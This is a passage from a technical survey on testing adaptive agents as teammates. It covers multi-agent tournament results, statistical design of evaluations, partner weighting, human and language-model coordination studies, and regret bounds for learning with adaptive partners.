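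Ordinary Q-learning had the highest average reward, at 0.714. RVσ(t), which shifts its action probabilities towards actions that earn higher rewards, averaged 0.710, and the difference could be due to chance. A random agent averaged 0.480. Q-learning was the best algorithm, or statistically tied for best, in 10 of the 13 families of games. It outperformed AWESOME and Meta, two algorithms that monitor the other player's behaviour and switch strategies in response.

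Reaching an equilibrium did not guarantee a high reward. AWESOME almost always reached a Nash equilibrium when it played a copy of itself, but it earned less with copies than with other partners. Its designers had not specified which equilibrium copies should aim for, and the MALT version took the first one that its solver found, even if another was better for both players. Fictitious play tended to miscoordinate with copies of itself, and sometimes lost as much reward this way as two copiers do. In games that reward the players for choosing different actions, some of these pairs chose the same action in every recorded round and earned nothing.

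Q-learning's success partly reflects the design of the test. Zawadzki and colleagues took most settings from earlier papers without tuning them, and Q-learning has only three settings, all easy to choose. The settings for another algorithm, GIGA-WoLF, came from experiments that ran for a million rounds and were designed to produce smooth graphs. Q-learning had also almost stopped exploring before the recorded rounds began, so its score leaves out what it lost while learning. The result is good evidence that a tournament should include simple baselines, but weaker evidence that Q-learning would make the best ad hoc teammate.

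### Later tournaments and the length of the game

Other tournaments have had different winners. *Hedging Algorithms and Repeated Matrix Games* (Bouzy, Métivier and Pellier, 2018) compares three earlier ones. Q-learning did best in the MALT study and fictitious play did best in another. In Bouzy's earlier study, UCB and M3 did best in games with mixed interests, while Exp3 did best in cooperative games and games of pure conflict. An algorithm that chose between UCB and M3 in every round won the 2018 paper's new tournament, averaging 5.03 points against 4.67 for the runner-up.

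Results can differ between games even within one small tournament. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced LOLA, an algorithm that accounts for how its opponent learns. In a round-robin against other learners, LOLA had the highest return in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but in matching pennies, a game of pure conflict, its return was only within the margin of error of the best.

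The length of the game can change the ranking too. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 algorithms in two-player games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. The table shows how five of them ranked by average payoff across all games and partners.

| Algorithm | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 50,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Fictitious play | 2nd | 8th | 14th |
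| WoLF-PHC | 17th | 11th | 13th |
| Q-learning | 17th | 17th | 7th |
| CJAL | 24th | 14th | 14th |

CJAL looked promising after 100,000 rounds in 2012, but when games lasted only 100 rounds it ranked about as low as an agent that moved at random. Fictitious play had its best results in short games. S++, which switches among ready-made strategies according to how much it expects to earn, came first at all three game lengths. It was also the only algorithm to rank near the top on all six of the study's measures, which included worst-case performance and two elimination tournaments.

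### What counts as an independent run

The 100,000 rounds of a match are not independent observations, because an early accident can determine everything that follows. Suppose two learners play the crate game and settle on one door, so that each of the last 20,000 rounds earns 10 points if they settled on the left door and 6 if they settled on the right. In ten matches, they settle on the left door seven times, for an average of 8.8 points. A tester who treats the 200,000 recorded rounds as independent will report a 95% confidence interval of 8.79 to 8.81. Resampling the ten matches gives an interval of 7.6 to 10. The second interval is correct, because another match could easily settle on the other door.

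The unit of analysis should therefore be a run, meaning one complete learning history from a fresh start. If a tester plays G games with R runs in each, the variance of the average is

σ_G²/G + σ_R²/(GR),

where σ_G² is the variance between games and σ_R² is the variance between runs of the same game. Suppose both standard deviations are 0.2 and the tester can afford 100 runs. One run in each of 100 games gives a standard error of 0.028, while ten runs in each of ten games give 0.066. Zawadzki and colleagues ran each match only once for this reason. Repeated runs are still necessary if the tester wants to know how much results vary within a particular game.

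Playing more matches does not always add independent runs. In *CATArena* (2025), coding agents write programs that compete in games, then revise them after seeing the results and logs. For the competitive games, the researchers played enough matches to keep fluctuations in the score table below 5%. This makes the scores of those particular programs reliable, but it does not measure how much the programs would differ if the agents wrote them again.

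### Resampling training runs

If the agents' networks are trained before the tournament, matches that share a training run are not independent, just as entries in a cross-play matrix that share a run are not. Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, account for this by resampling whole training runs. They treat the choice between training methods as a game, called a meta-game, in which each player picks a method and receives the average payoff of the agents that method produces.

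1. Train each method with several random seeds. Li and Wellman used 10 seeds for each of 17 methods, three of which were simple hand-written strategies.
2. Play every resulting agent with every other and record the average payoffs.
3. For each method, draw ten of its runs at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
4. Average the payoffs over the drawn runs to get a table of methods against methods, and calculate the statistics of interest.
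5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and report how much the statistics vary. Li and Wellman did this a million times, which was cheap because they reused the payoffs from step 2.

In the study, agents negotiated over how to divide a pool of goods that each player valued differently. Their policies were frozen during the matches, so the study compares training methods and does not test learning during play. A tester can use the same resampling with agents that keep learning, as long as each match starts from the saved result of a training run.

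Resampling the two sides separately is also called the pigeonhole bootstrap, after *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007). If a resample contains one tested agent twice and one partner three times, their match counts six times. The method is approximate. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) cites a proof that no resampling method gives exactly the right variance when two sources of variation cross this way.

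When a method plays itself, the tester should average only the pairings between different runs, as the cross-play average does. With ten runs, 10 of the 100 pairings match a run with itself, so including them would give an average of 10 to agents that score 100 in self-play and 0 in cross-play.

### How partner weights choose the winner

A simple average over partners gives every entrant in the tournament equal weight. Bouzy and colleagues give an example of how much this matters. They ran three algorithms in 1,000 random games with payoffs between −9 and 9:

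- UCB favours actions with a high average reward, plus a bonus for those it has rarely tried.
- Greedy plays the best response to its partner's last action.
- S keeps an action as long as it pays well enough.

The table gives each algorithm's average payoff with each partner, combining both player positions.

| Tested algorithm | With UCB | With Greedy | With S |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 4.44 | 4.09 | 5.82 |
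| Greedy | 4.51 | 3.08 | 4.68 |
| S | 4.24 | 4.35 | 4.92 |

Each algorithm wins with some mix of partners:

| Mix of partners | UCB's score | Greedy's score | S's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 4.78 | 4.09 | 4.50 | UCB |
| 10% UCB, 90% Greedy | 4.12 | 3.22 | 4.34 | S |
| All UCB | 4.44 | 4.51 | 4.24 | Greedy |

If every partner is either UCB or Greedy, S overtakes UCB once more than about 43% of them are Greedy. Greedy's win in the last row is less certain, because its lead is only 0.07 points and some payoffs changed by up to 0.12 when Bouzy and colleagues repeated the matches.

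To reduce the influence of weak entrants, Bouzy and colleagues use an elimination tournament. They remove the worst algorithm once it is clearly behind or the ranking has long been stable, and delete the points the others earned against it. They repeat this until one algorithm is left. In the example, Greedy would be eliminated first and UCB would beat S. But elimination is itself a choice of weights, since it gives zero weight to the weakest partners, and an ad hoc team agent may well have to work with one.

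Near-identical entrants also distort the results. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes three agents where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time, so no agent is better than the others. If someone enters a second copy of C, ranking by average win rate puts B first and A last, because B now has two opponents it usually beats. Several seeds of the same learning algorithm can have the same effect, so a tester should average the results within each algorithm before averaging across algorithms.

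Balduzzi and colleagues propose weights that adjust automatically. Their method, Nash averaging, finds a mix of agents that no other mix can beat on average and scores each agent against it. If there are several such mixes, it uses the most even one. With two copies of C, each copy gets half of C's original weight, and all the agents tie again. But the method applies only to games of pure conflict, and users can't choose the weights themselves.

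Li and Wellman use a related measure called NE-regret, which is the payoff a method loses, compared with the best available method, when its partners come from an equilibrium of the meta-game. In one version of the negotiation game, NE-regret and the simple average produce different winners. G-Search had the highest simple average (6.22, against 6.16 for G-Search-R-NaD), but G-Search-R-NaD had the lower NE-regret (0.002, against 0.010). The difference in NE-regret is within the margin of error. G-Search-IDPPO came third by simple average and eighth by NE-regret. Li and Wellman prefer NE-regret because success against weak strategies can inflate a simple average, but they add that a tester who expects partners with particular flaws should use weights that reflect those flaws.

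Equilibrium weights can also give odd results for teams. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) extend protection against copies to games with any number of players and any mix of interests. They find the agreement that players would lose the most by breaking, then rate each strategy by how much a player would gain or lose by switching to it. In the crate game, this agreement has both robots go left 37.5% of the time and right the rest of the time. A robot that always goes left instead loses 3.75 points a crate on average, and so does one that always goes right. The two strategies therefore get the same rating, even though two left-goers earn 10 points a crate and two right-goers earn 6.

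As in the warehouse example, the best weights for an ad hoc team agent are usually estimates of how common each kind of partner will be. If nobody knows these frequencies, the tester can report which algorithm wins across a range of plausible mixes, as in the example with UCB and Greedy. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy published only averages over all partners, so readers cannot recalculate their 2012 results with other weights.

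### Running a new tournament

1. **Horizon.** Choose the number of rounds from the agent's expected use. If a job lasts 100 rounds, a score from the end of a 100,000-round match is of little use. If the length is unknown, report several, as Crandall and colleagues did.
2. **Exploration and learning rates.** Tune every algorithm with the same amount of computation, on games and partners that do not appear in the final test. Publish the settings and say whether scores include exploratory actions. In the crate game, two robots that have settled on the left earn about 9.5 points a crate instead of 10 if each chooses a random door 5% of the time.
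3. **Field of entrants.** Include simple baselines such as Q-learning and fictitious play, and report matches between copies separately. Add fixed-behaviour partners of similar skill as a control, and hold out some partners at each level that the conclusions are meant to cover.
4. **Player order.** Play every match in every order of the players. Two players have two orders and three players have six.
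5. **Independent runs.** Reset all the agents before each match and treat the whole match as one observation. If agents share training runs, resample the training runs.
6. **Confidence intervals.** Compare two algorithms by the difference between their scores in the same game, position and partnership, which removes variation that affects both. For an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of δ at the 5% level, the tester needs about 7.8σ²/δ² such pairs of runs, where σ is the standard deviation of the differences. Detecting half a point per crate when σ is 2 points takes about 125 pairs. Choose the main comparison in advance, and correct for multiple testing in the rest.
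7. **Learning curves.** Plot the average payoff over the whole match, with an interval that reflects variation between runs. Suppose one pair of learners chooses doors at random for 50 crates before settling on the left, and another does so for 5,000. Both pairs end up earning 10 points a crate, but over the first 100 crates they average 700 and 400 points.
8. **Partner weights.** Fix the weights before seeing the results. Publish the full table of scores by algorithm and partner, so that someone who expects different partners can apply other weights.

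## Testing with people and language-model agents

A person cannot be reset between runs as a software partner can. People learn the task and their partner's behaviour as they play, and carry what they learn into the next condition. *Partner familiarity enhances performance in a manual precision task* describes knowledge of a partner as a forward model, which helps someone predict what that partner will do next. That knowledge can also mislead people when the partner changes. Someone who has seen one robot give way may expect the next to do the same, and hold out for longer.

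### Designs that allow for learning

Suppose people deliver 70% of their crates when their first partner is agent X and 60% when it is agent Y, and practice adds 15 percentage points with whichever agent comes second. If everyone starts with X, X averages 70% and Y averages 75%, so the worse agent scores higher. Counterbalancing the order, so that half the participants start with X and half with Y, recovers the 10-point difference. X then averages (70 + 85)/2 = 77.5% and Y averages (60 + 75)/2 = 67.5%.

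This works only if practice helps both agents equally. Suppose practice with X teaches people a habit that adds 25 points to their later score with Y, while practice with Y adds only 5 points to their later score with X. Both agents then average 72.5%, and the difference between them disappears. A tester can check for this by comparing only the scores from each person's first agent, which are still 70% for X and 60% for Y. That comparison is less precise because it uses half the data and compares different people. If large carry-over is likely, a between-subjects design, in which each person plays with only one agent, is better.

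Practice before measurement also helps, because people usually improve fastest at the start. *Adaptation and Transfer of Robot Motion Policies for Close Proximity Human-Robot Interaction* describes an experiment that began with a practice phase. Half the participants then started with an adaptive robot, and half with a non-adaptive one that always moved straight to its goal. Any improvement with the non-adaptive robot had to come from the people. If success rose by 10 points over a session with that robot and by 25 with the adaptive one, the extra 15 points would reflect the robot's adaptation and people's responses to it.

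Averages can hide such trends, as in the Hanabi example, so a tester should also report the score in each episode. A rising score does not show who adapted, but a tester can examine recordings to find out. *Becoming Team Members* did this for people and a robot in a search-and-rescue task, coding both stable patterns of behaviour and sudden changes.

### NestRL's user study

Biswas and colleagues used several of these methods to compare NestRL's agent with PACE in the three-recipe kitchen. They recruited 25 people online, six of whom had never played Overcooked. Each person played one practice episode and ten trial episodes with rule-based partners, then two rounds of five episodes with each agent in counterbalanced order. Participants earned a bonus for every round in which the team delivered all five dishes.

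| Measure | NestRL | PACE | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a delivery | 79.6% | 52.0% | 0.024 |
| Trend over the five episodes | Rising | Roughly flat | 0.008 |
| "How rushed did you feel?" (1–7) | 4.92 | 6.64 | 0.001 |
| "The agent adapted to me" (1–7) | 4.42 | 2.56 | 0.018 |
| "The agent was proactive" (1–7) | 4.24 | 2.92 | 0.071 |

The sample is large enough to suggest which agent is better with people like these, but not to estimate the difference precisely. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 51 percentage points for the difference in deliveries. Treating the 250 episodes with each agent as independent would give an interval of 20 to 36 points, which is too narrow because each person contributed ten of those episodes.

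The interval is wide because the individual differences varied greatly, with a standard deviation of about 57 points. With this variation, a study of 25 people has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 32 points, and an observed difference must be at least about 24 points to be statistically significant. If the true advantage were 14 points, a study of this size would usually miss it, and would overstate it whenever the result was significant. Detecting an advantage of that size with 80% probability would take about 135 people.

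General practice is an unlikely explanation for the rise with NestRL's agent, because people could practise the game equally well with PACE, where the trend was different. But the people may have done much of the adapting. In simulation, NestRL's agent usually committed to a recipe first, and participants may have learned to follow it. Clearing the agent's memory before every episode in some rounds would show how much of the rise remains when only the person remembers earlier episodes.

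The study also compares two complete systems, and Biswas and colleagues do not report a test with people in which the same architecture was trained both ways, so the result cannot show how much of the advantage comes from nested training. The study gives little evidence about longer partnerships, because each round lasted only five episodes and participants were told that every round brought a different partner.

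### A model of people who may or may not adapt

*Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) builds a simple model of human adaptation into a robot's planning. In the model, a person has a preferred way of doing the task and considers only the last k steps. If the robot has mostly been doing the task differently during those steps, the person switches to the robot's way with probability α, called the person's adaptability, and otherwise carries on as before.

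The robot cannot observe α, so it first treats five possible values as equally likely, then updates their probabilities using Bayes' rule. The model also includes a small amount of random behaviour, which the table omits. The first disagreement does not count as a refusal, because the person has not yet seen what the robot is trying to do.

| Probability that α is | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Average α |
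|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |
| After one refusal | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.25 |
| After two refusals | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 0.17 |
| After a switch instead | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |

The robot first pushes for the better way of doing the task. If the person seems unlikely to switch, it goes along with the person's way, because finishing the task the worse way is better than not finishing it.

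Nikolaidis and colleagues tested this online with 69 people and a simulated robot. Each person helped the robot carry a table out of a room by choosing which way to rotate it, and the table moved only if both chose the same direction. In the better result, the robot faced the door so that its sensor could see the exit. The instructions nudged people towards the opposite result, and the researchers excluded anyone who already preferred the robot's choice. Without that exclusion, some teams would have had no disagreement to resolve.

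Each participant worked with one of three robots. One always pressed for the better result, one used the model of adaptability, and one learned the person's preference by swapping roles with them, a method called cross-training. With the model-based robot, 13 of 23 people (57%) switched to the better result, compared with 6 of 23 (26%) after cross-training. The reported p-value is 0.036, but a standard correction for small samples raises it to about 0.07, so the evidence is only suggestive.

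On its own, the proportion of people who adapt to an agent is a poor measure of leadership. Everyone adapted to the robot that never gave in, because the table would not move otherwise. People rated the model-based robot as more trustworthy than that one (p = 0.048), although their satisfaction did not differ significantly. A test of leadership should therefore also measure whether people would want to work with the agent again.

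The assumed memory length, k, also matters. In a pilot study with 30 people, Nikolaidis and colleagues set k to 1, and in 23% of cases the person and the robot kept swapping directions, like the two copiers in the matching game. When a person returned to their original choice, the robot had just switched to that choice, so it misclassified stubbornness as adaptation. Setting k to 3 let the robot detect when a person was returning to an earlier preference. The researchers caution that people will adapt in more complicated ways in tasks where they reflect on a long history or on what their partner believes.

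### How seldom studies let both sides adapt

*Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* defines co-adaptation as two or more parties changing their behaviour or mental models concurrently as they work together. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* reviews 50 works, of which only 7 have both sides adapting and only 11 follow the interaction beyond a single episode. These works were selected to cover a range of mechanisms, so the proportions do not estimate rates across the field. The review recommends benchmarks that keep the same partners together over repeated episodes and compare each result with what the better partner could achieve alone.

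Another review, *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024), classifies about 84% of the studies it examined as two-way, but this high percentage reflects how the studies were chosen. Kumar, Chen and Wang searched specifically for co-learning and mutual adaptation, and aimed to exclude studies in which only the agent adapted. Their search found 373 records, including duplicates, and they kept 77 reports. Some studies in the review tested 7 or 10 people and one tested 170, so NestRL's 25 participants are not unusually few.

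### Language models as partners

A language model's weights usually stay fixed during a test, but the model is still a reactive teammate because each reply depends on the conversation so far. It can adopt a partner's vocabulary, act on an earlier agreement or change its plan after a failure.

Unlike a person, a language-model agent can be reset by starting a new conversation and clearing any notes it has stored from earlier ones. The tester should record the exact model version, instructions and sampling settings, because changing any of them can make the agent behave like a different partner.

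Instructions can also make a partner more or less adaptive. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) uses a game in which two players each describe the same image and earn more if their sentences are similar. In one version, an AI agent is instructed to strongly prefer reusing its partner's phrasing, and in another it is instructed to keep its own expressions consistent. A tester could use scripted players to check that the instructions have the intended effect, then use both versions of the agent as partners.

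### The Collaboration Gap

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 language models on six-by-six mazes. Two agents each received a copy of the maze with about half the squares hidden, and together the copies showed the whole maze. The agents could talk however they liked but had to agree on every move, within 50 turns. Another language model then read the conversation and extracted the route.

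The main score is the fraction of the shortest route that the team completed. If the shortest route has 8 steps and the team stops 2 steps from the goal, the score is (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. Davidson and colleagues also had each model solve the maze alone, first with the whole maze visible and then with both half-hidden copies of it. The second solo test checks whether a model can combine the information when it doesn't need to communicate. They collected 100 samples in each solo condition, 100 with two copies of the same model, and at least 50 for each pairing of different models.

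Almost every model did worse with a copy of itself than alone, and the drop was often especially large for small models distilled from larger ones. When different models worked together, their score could depend substantially on which one spoke first. A strong model, o3, and a weaker one, GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. A test in which the evaluated agent always speaks first would therefore measure only how well it does in that position.

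Adaptation may explain part of this difference. When o3 started, it set out a coordinate system and asked for the missing information. In an example where GPT-4.1-mini started, o3 partly copied its looser style and planned only the next few moves. Davidson and colleagues also swapped models partway through a conversation. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of weaker models, but the longer two weak models had talked before o3 joined, the less it helped.

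These models date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. Each conversation also covered only one maze, so the test measures adjustment within a single task but not whether agents improve with a familiar partner.

### Language models over repeated interactions

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) used a picture game to study repeated interaction. On each turn, one player described one of ten abstract figures and the other tried to pick it out, and then they swapped roles. Every pair played 50 turns, in five blocks that each included all ten figures. The AI player was GPT-5, and the researchers did not tell people whether their partner was human.

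| Pair | Accuracy in the first block | Later accuracy | Length of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% in block 5 | Fell from 20 words to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% by block 4 | Fell from 58 words to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | About 70% in block 5 | About 30 words in block 5 |

The two copies of GPT-5 started poorly but reached 99%, which suggests that they built up shared descriptions during the game. That score poorly predicted how GPT-5 would do with people. One possible reason is that players generally changed a description less if it had worked the last time, but GPT-5 showed no significant tendency to do this when its partner was a person.

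Jones and colleagues then instructed GPT-5 to use short, human-like comparisons such as "leaping dancer". Its descriptions became as short as people's and accuracy improved slightly, but mixed pairs still did much worse than human pairs, so differences in style explain only part of the gap.

In the first experiment, 59 of the 168 people recruited did not finish, in some cases because they or their partner disconnected. If people are more likely to leave when an agent frustrates them, the results from the remaining pairs will make that agent look better than it is. Testers should report dropouts separately for each agent.

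Shared wording does not prove that agents have adapted to each other. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with 42 human pairs in a similar game. They also made artificial pairs by combining rounds about the same shape, at a similar stage, from two conversations. The speakers in these pairs had both described the shape before, but never to each other.

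Among people, a turn was much more likely to contain shared vocabulary in real pairs than in artificial ones. Among the GPT-5 agents, about 98% of turns contained it in both cases. The agents' shared vocabulary could therefore come from similar training and long descriptions. However, a measure already at 98% leaves little room to detect adaptation. The agents' games also ended early if one revealed the answer, so each shape came up only 1.7 times per game on average, compared with 3.9 for people. The study is good evidence that testers need to compare real pairs with artificial ones, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-5 cannot adapt to a partner.

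Groups of agents can show the same ambiguity. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), agents repeatedly met in pairs and tried to choose the same name from a list. When each agent saw the list in a different order, five models took 75 to 129 interactions to converge but still settled on the same name, which suggests that they shared a preference for it before they met. Testers cannot rely on such shared preferences, however. In the games in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), agents chose inconsistently between conventions while presenting their own choice as the natural one.

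An agent can also score well with copies of itself by following a fixed habit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a six-player, ten-round game. Each player starts with 40 units and adds 0, 2 or 4 units to a common fund every round. If the fund ends below 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. Players have individual payoffs, so the game is not purely cooperative, but the best response to scripted partners is easy to calculate.

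If the other five players put in 2 units every round, they contribute 100 in total. The tested agent can add 20 and keep 20, or add nothing and keep an average of 40(1 − p), so contributing is better only when p is above 0.5. If the others never contribute, the group cannot reach the target, and anything the tested agent contributes is wasted.

Four of the five models contributed about an equal share when they played with copies of themselves and there was any risk, which looks like successful cooperation. But none of them consistently played the best response to scripted partners, and none stopped contributing altogether when contributions were wasted. Several correctly identified which option paid more at different levels of risk, yet hardly changed what they contributed. In mixed groups, one player who held back in the last round could make the whole group fail, because six equal shares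 add up to exactly the 120 needed. All five were production models of the kind companies might run in large numbers, and stronger models may respond differently.

A tester can measure adaptation more directly by clearing one agent's record of earlier rounds while the other keeps its own. Suppose two agents play the picture game under all four combinations, with these results in the final block:

| | Agent B remembers | Agent B's record is cleared |
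|---|---|---|
| Agent A remembers | 95% | 70% |
| Agent A's record is cleared | 66% | 56% |

Agent A's memory alone adds 14 points and agent B's alone adds 10, but together they add 39. The remaining 15 points appear only when both agents have memory. With a human partner, the tester can clear only the agent's memory, and so cannot run half of the conditions in this table.

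## Judging how far a result extends to unknown partners

A test can include only a finite number of adaptive partners, and an agent that does well with all of them may fail with one that differs slightly. The prober from the warehouse example goes left for six crates and then copies its partner's previous choice. The table shows how many points the prober scores over 100 crates with bounded-memory partners. These partners start at the right-hand door and play a best response to the prober's last few choices.

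| Partner's memory, in crates | Best possible | Prober |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 990 |
| 5 | 980 | 980 |
| 10 | 960 | 960 |
| 15 | 940 | 930 |
| 16 | 930 | 564 |

In a pool with memories of one to ten crates, the prober would get a perfect score. But a partner with a memory of 16 crates has to see seven left-hand choices before it switches, and the prober stops after six. A longer probe would only raise the memory length at which the prober fails, and it would waste more crates with partners that never switch.

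Loftin and Oliehoek prove that for every learning algorithm, there are adaptive partners with which it fails to learn to cooperate reliably, even if partners always let it recover from earlier mistakes. Their proof depends on how long an agent needs to judge a strategy.

### Flexible and open-ended partners

Suppose the tested agent plays the same action e from some point onwards. Its partner is flexible if the agent's average payoff then settles at a predictable rate, whatever happened earlier. Formally, each action e has a long-run value μ_e, and there are constants c and r, with r above 1/4, such that after any history

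E | (average payoff over the next s rounds) − μ_e | ≤ c / s^r.

The copier in the two-door crate game is flexible. An agent that starts going left misses at most one crate, so its average over s crates is within 10/s of the long-run value of 10. A trial of 20 crates, started at any stage of the game, gives an estimate within half a point of that value.

A partner is open-ended if each action has the same long-run value after every history. The agent can always recover from early mistakes, but recovery can take arbitrarily long. Fictitious play is open-ended in games with a shared payoff, but it is not flexible, because the more rounds it has played, the longer it takes to switch actions. The grim-trigger partner is neither open-ended nor flexible, because one wrong action permanently lowers the agent's long-run payoff.

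Some older algorithms come with guarantees for flexible partners. The strategic experts algorithm, published in 2003, tries its options over longer and longer stretches, and in the long run it does as well as the best of them. A later algorithm, "follow or explore", also allows the necessary trial length to grow with the history, provided it grows more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds played. This condition can fail when the partner uses fictitious play. After 10,000 rounds, the fourth root is 10, but such a partner may need 10,001 rounds to change its behaviour.

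### The impossibility theorem

Loftin and Oliehoek use a matching game with N actions, in which the players earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. The game never ends, and they measure long-run policy regret per round relative to the N fixed actions. If N is at least 3, then for any learning algorithm and any δ between 0 and (N − 2)/N, there is an open-ended partner with which the algorithm's regret is at least

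½ ((N − 2)/N − δ)².

Each algorithm has its own troublesome partner, which knows the algorithm but cannot predict its random choices. The proof covers learners that eventually commit to one action and learners that never stop exploring, then combines the two cases.

A learner can do badly by committing to an action too early. Suppose it tries each of ten actions 100 times, then keeps the one with the highest average. Its partner plays at random for those 1,000 rounds, so the learner's choice is down to luck. After that, the partner plays action 7 whenever the learner has just played it, and otherwise keeps playing at random. Always playing 7 would earn 1 a round in the long run. The learner settles on 7 with a probability of 10% and otherwise earns 0.1 a round, so its expected payoff is 0.19 a round and its regret is 0.81.

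The same trick works with any learner that eventually commits. When such a learner plays with a random partner, there is some round τ by which it has committed with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The partner plays at random until then and afterwards cooperates only on the action that the learner was least likely to choose, which has a probability of at most 1/N. The learner's expected payoff is at most

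δ + 1/N + 1/N.

The regret is at least 1 − 1/N − 1/N − δ = (N − 2)/N − δ. The first 1/N is the chance that the learner picked the right action, and the second is what it earns from chance matches if it picked a wrong one. The δ allows for a learner that has not committed by round τ.

A learner can also do badly by switching actions too soon. Suppose it tries each of the ten actions for 100 rounds, then each for 200, then each for 300, and so on forever. Its partner plays at random for exactly as long as each trial lasts, and would join the learner in the next round if the learner kept the same action. Because the learner always switches first, it earns 0.1 a round, although staying with any one of the ten actions would have earned 1 a round in the long run.

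A learner that switches at random times does little better. At the start of trial i, the partner calculates how many rounds to wait so that the learner will switch within that time with probability at least 1 − δ/2^(i+1). Over infinitely many trials, the chance that the learner ever takes longer to switch than its partner waits is then at most δ, and the regret is at least (N − 1)/N − δ.

A learner could also choose at random, at the start, whether it will ever commit. Let γ be the probability that it never does. Its regret is at least (N − 2)/N − γ − δ with the partner that exploits commitment, and at least γ((N − 1)/N − δ) with the partner that exploits exploration. Raising γ lowers the first bound and raises the second. If x stands for (N − 2)/N − δ, then whatever the value of γ, the larger bound is at least x²/(1 + x), which is more than the theorem's bound of x²/2. The table gives the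 bounds when δ is close to zero.

| Number of actions | Learner that commits | Learner that keeps exploring | Any learner, x²/2 | Any learner, x²/(1 + x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

When there are ten actions and the best earns 1 a round, no algorithm can guarantee more than 0.68 a round with every open-ended partner, compared with the 0.1 it would earn by chance. With two actions, the bound for learners that commit is zero, so the theorem doesn't cover the two-door crate game.

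Switching to open-ended regret, the more forgiving measure, does not help, because with an open-ended partner every history leads to the same long-run value.

### What bounded memory makes possible

Arora and colleagues proved in 2012 that no agent can be guaranteed low policy regret when its partner's memory is unbounded. Their proof uses a partner that remembers only the agent's first action. Suppose an agent goes left on the first crate with probability p, and its partner stops working for good if it does. The agent then loses a fraction p of its possible earnings on average, however long the game lasts. Every agent takes some first action with positive probability, so a partner like this exists for every agent. Loftin and Oliehoek's partners differ in that they always forgive.

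The outlook is better if the partner responds only to the agent's last m actions. Arora and colleagues turn an algorithm with low external regret into one with low policy regret by grouping rounds into batches:

1. Get an action from the algorithm.
2. Play that action for τ rounds, where τ is greater than m.
3. Report the average payoff to the algorithm as if it came from a single round.
4. Repeat until the game ends.

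We can see why this works with the copier. If both robots have been going right and the agent tries the left door for one crate, it earns nothing and may conclude that left is worse. If it instead goes left for ten crates, it averages 9 points per crate, compared with 5.4 when it then goes back to the right for ten.

Earlier batches can affect only the first m rounds of each new one. If the original algorithm's external regret over J rounds is at most R(J), and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then the policy regret over T rounds is at most

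τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer batches shrink the middle term, which covers the rounds affected by earlier batches, but they give the algorithm fewer decisions to learn from. When the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions and sees only its own payoffs, the best batch length grows in proportion to T^(1/3) and the regret in proportion to T^(2/3), so the regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. In 2018, Arora and colleagues reported that Dekel and others had since proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate.

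The guarantee tightens slowly. With two actions and a partner that remembers one round, the bound is about 0.92 per round over 100 rounds, 0.43 over 1,000 and 0.04 over a million. It is almost uninformative for a 100-crate job, although a batching agent may do much better than the bound in practice.

"Memory" must also refer only to the tested agent's actions. Liu and colleagues show that a partner with a memory of one round can still defeat a learner if it also remembers its own last action, because it can use that action to store information. For example, a grim-trigger partner can play its punishing action whenever the last round contained either the agent's mistake or its own punishment, so a single mistake is punished forever. A tester who reports a partner's memory length should therefore state whose actions the memory covers.

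Liu and colleagues instead require the influence of earlier rounds on the partner to fade. If the last L rounds are the same, anything earlier can change the probability of an action by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)), for some γ below 1. When γ is 0.5, the factor is 2 if L is 0 and about 1.07 if L is 3. Under this condition and a limit on how fast the alternative strategies change, regret per round can shrink towards zero, though the most general algorithm relies on an optimisation step that may be too slow to run. A copier that makes a random mistake 5% of the time meets the condition, but the ordinary copier does not, because any action the partner ever takes must remain possible after every history.

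### Tasks with many states

Even if a partner has bounded memory, an agent may not be able to learn to cooperate with it in a practical number of episodes. This is a problem in tasks such as cooking, where a policy specifies an action for every state. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies repeated episodes with partners that respond to the agent's recent policies. With two actions, ten states and five steps per episode, the agent has 2^50 deterministic policies, about a quadrillion. A partner might cooperate fully with only one of them, and trying the others gives no clue to which one it is. This can happen even if the partner considers only the agent's current policy and always responds to it in the same way.

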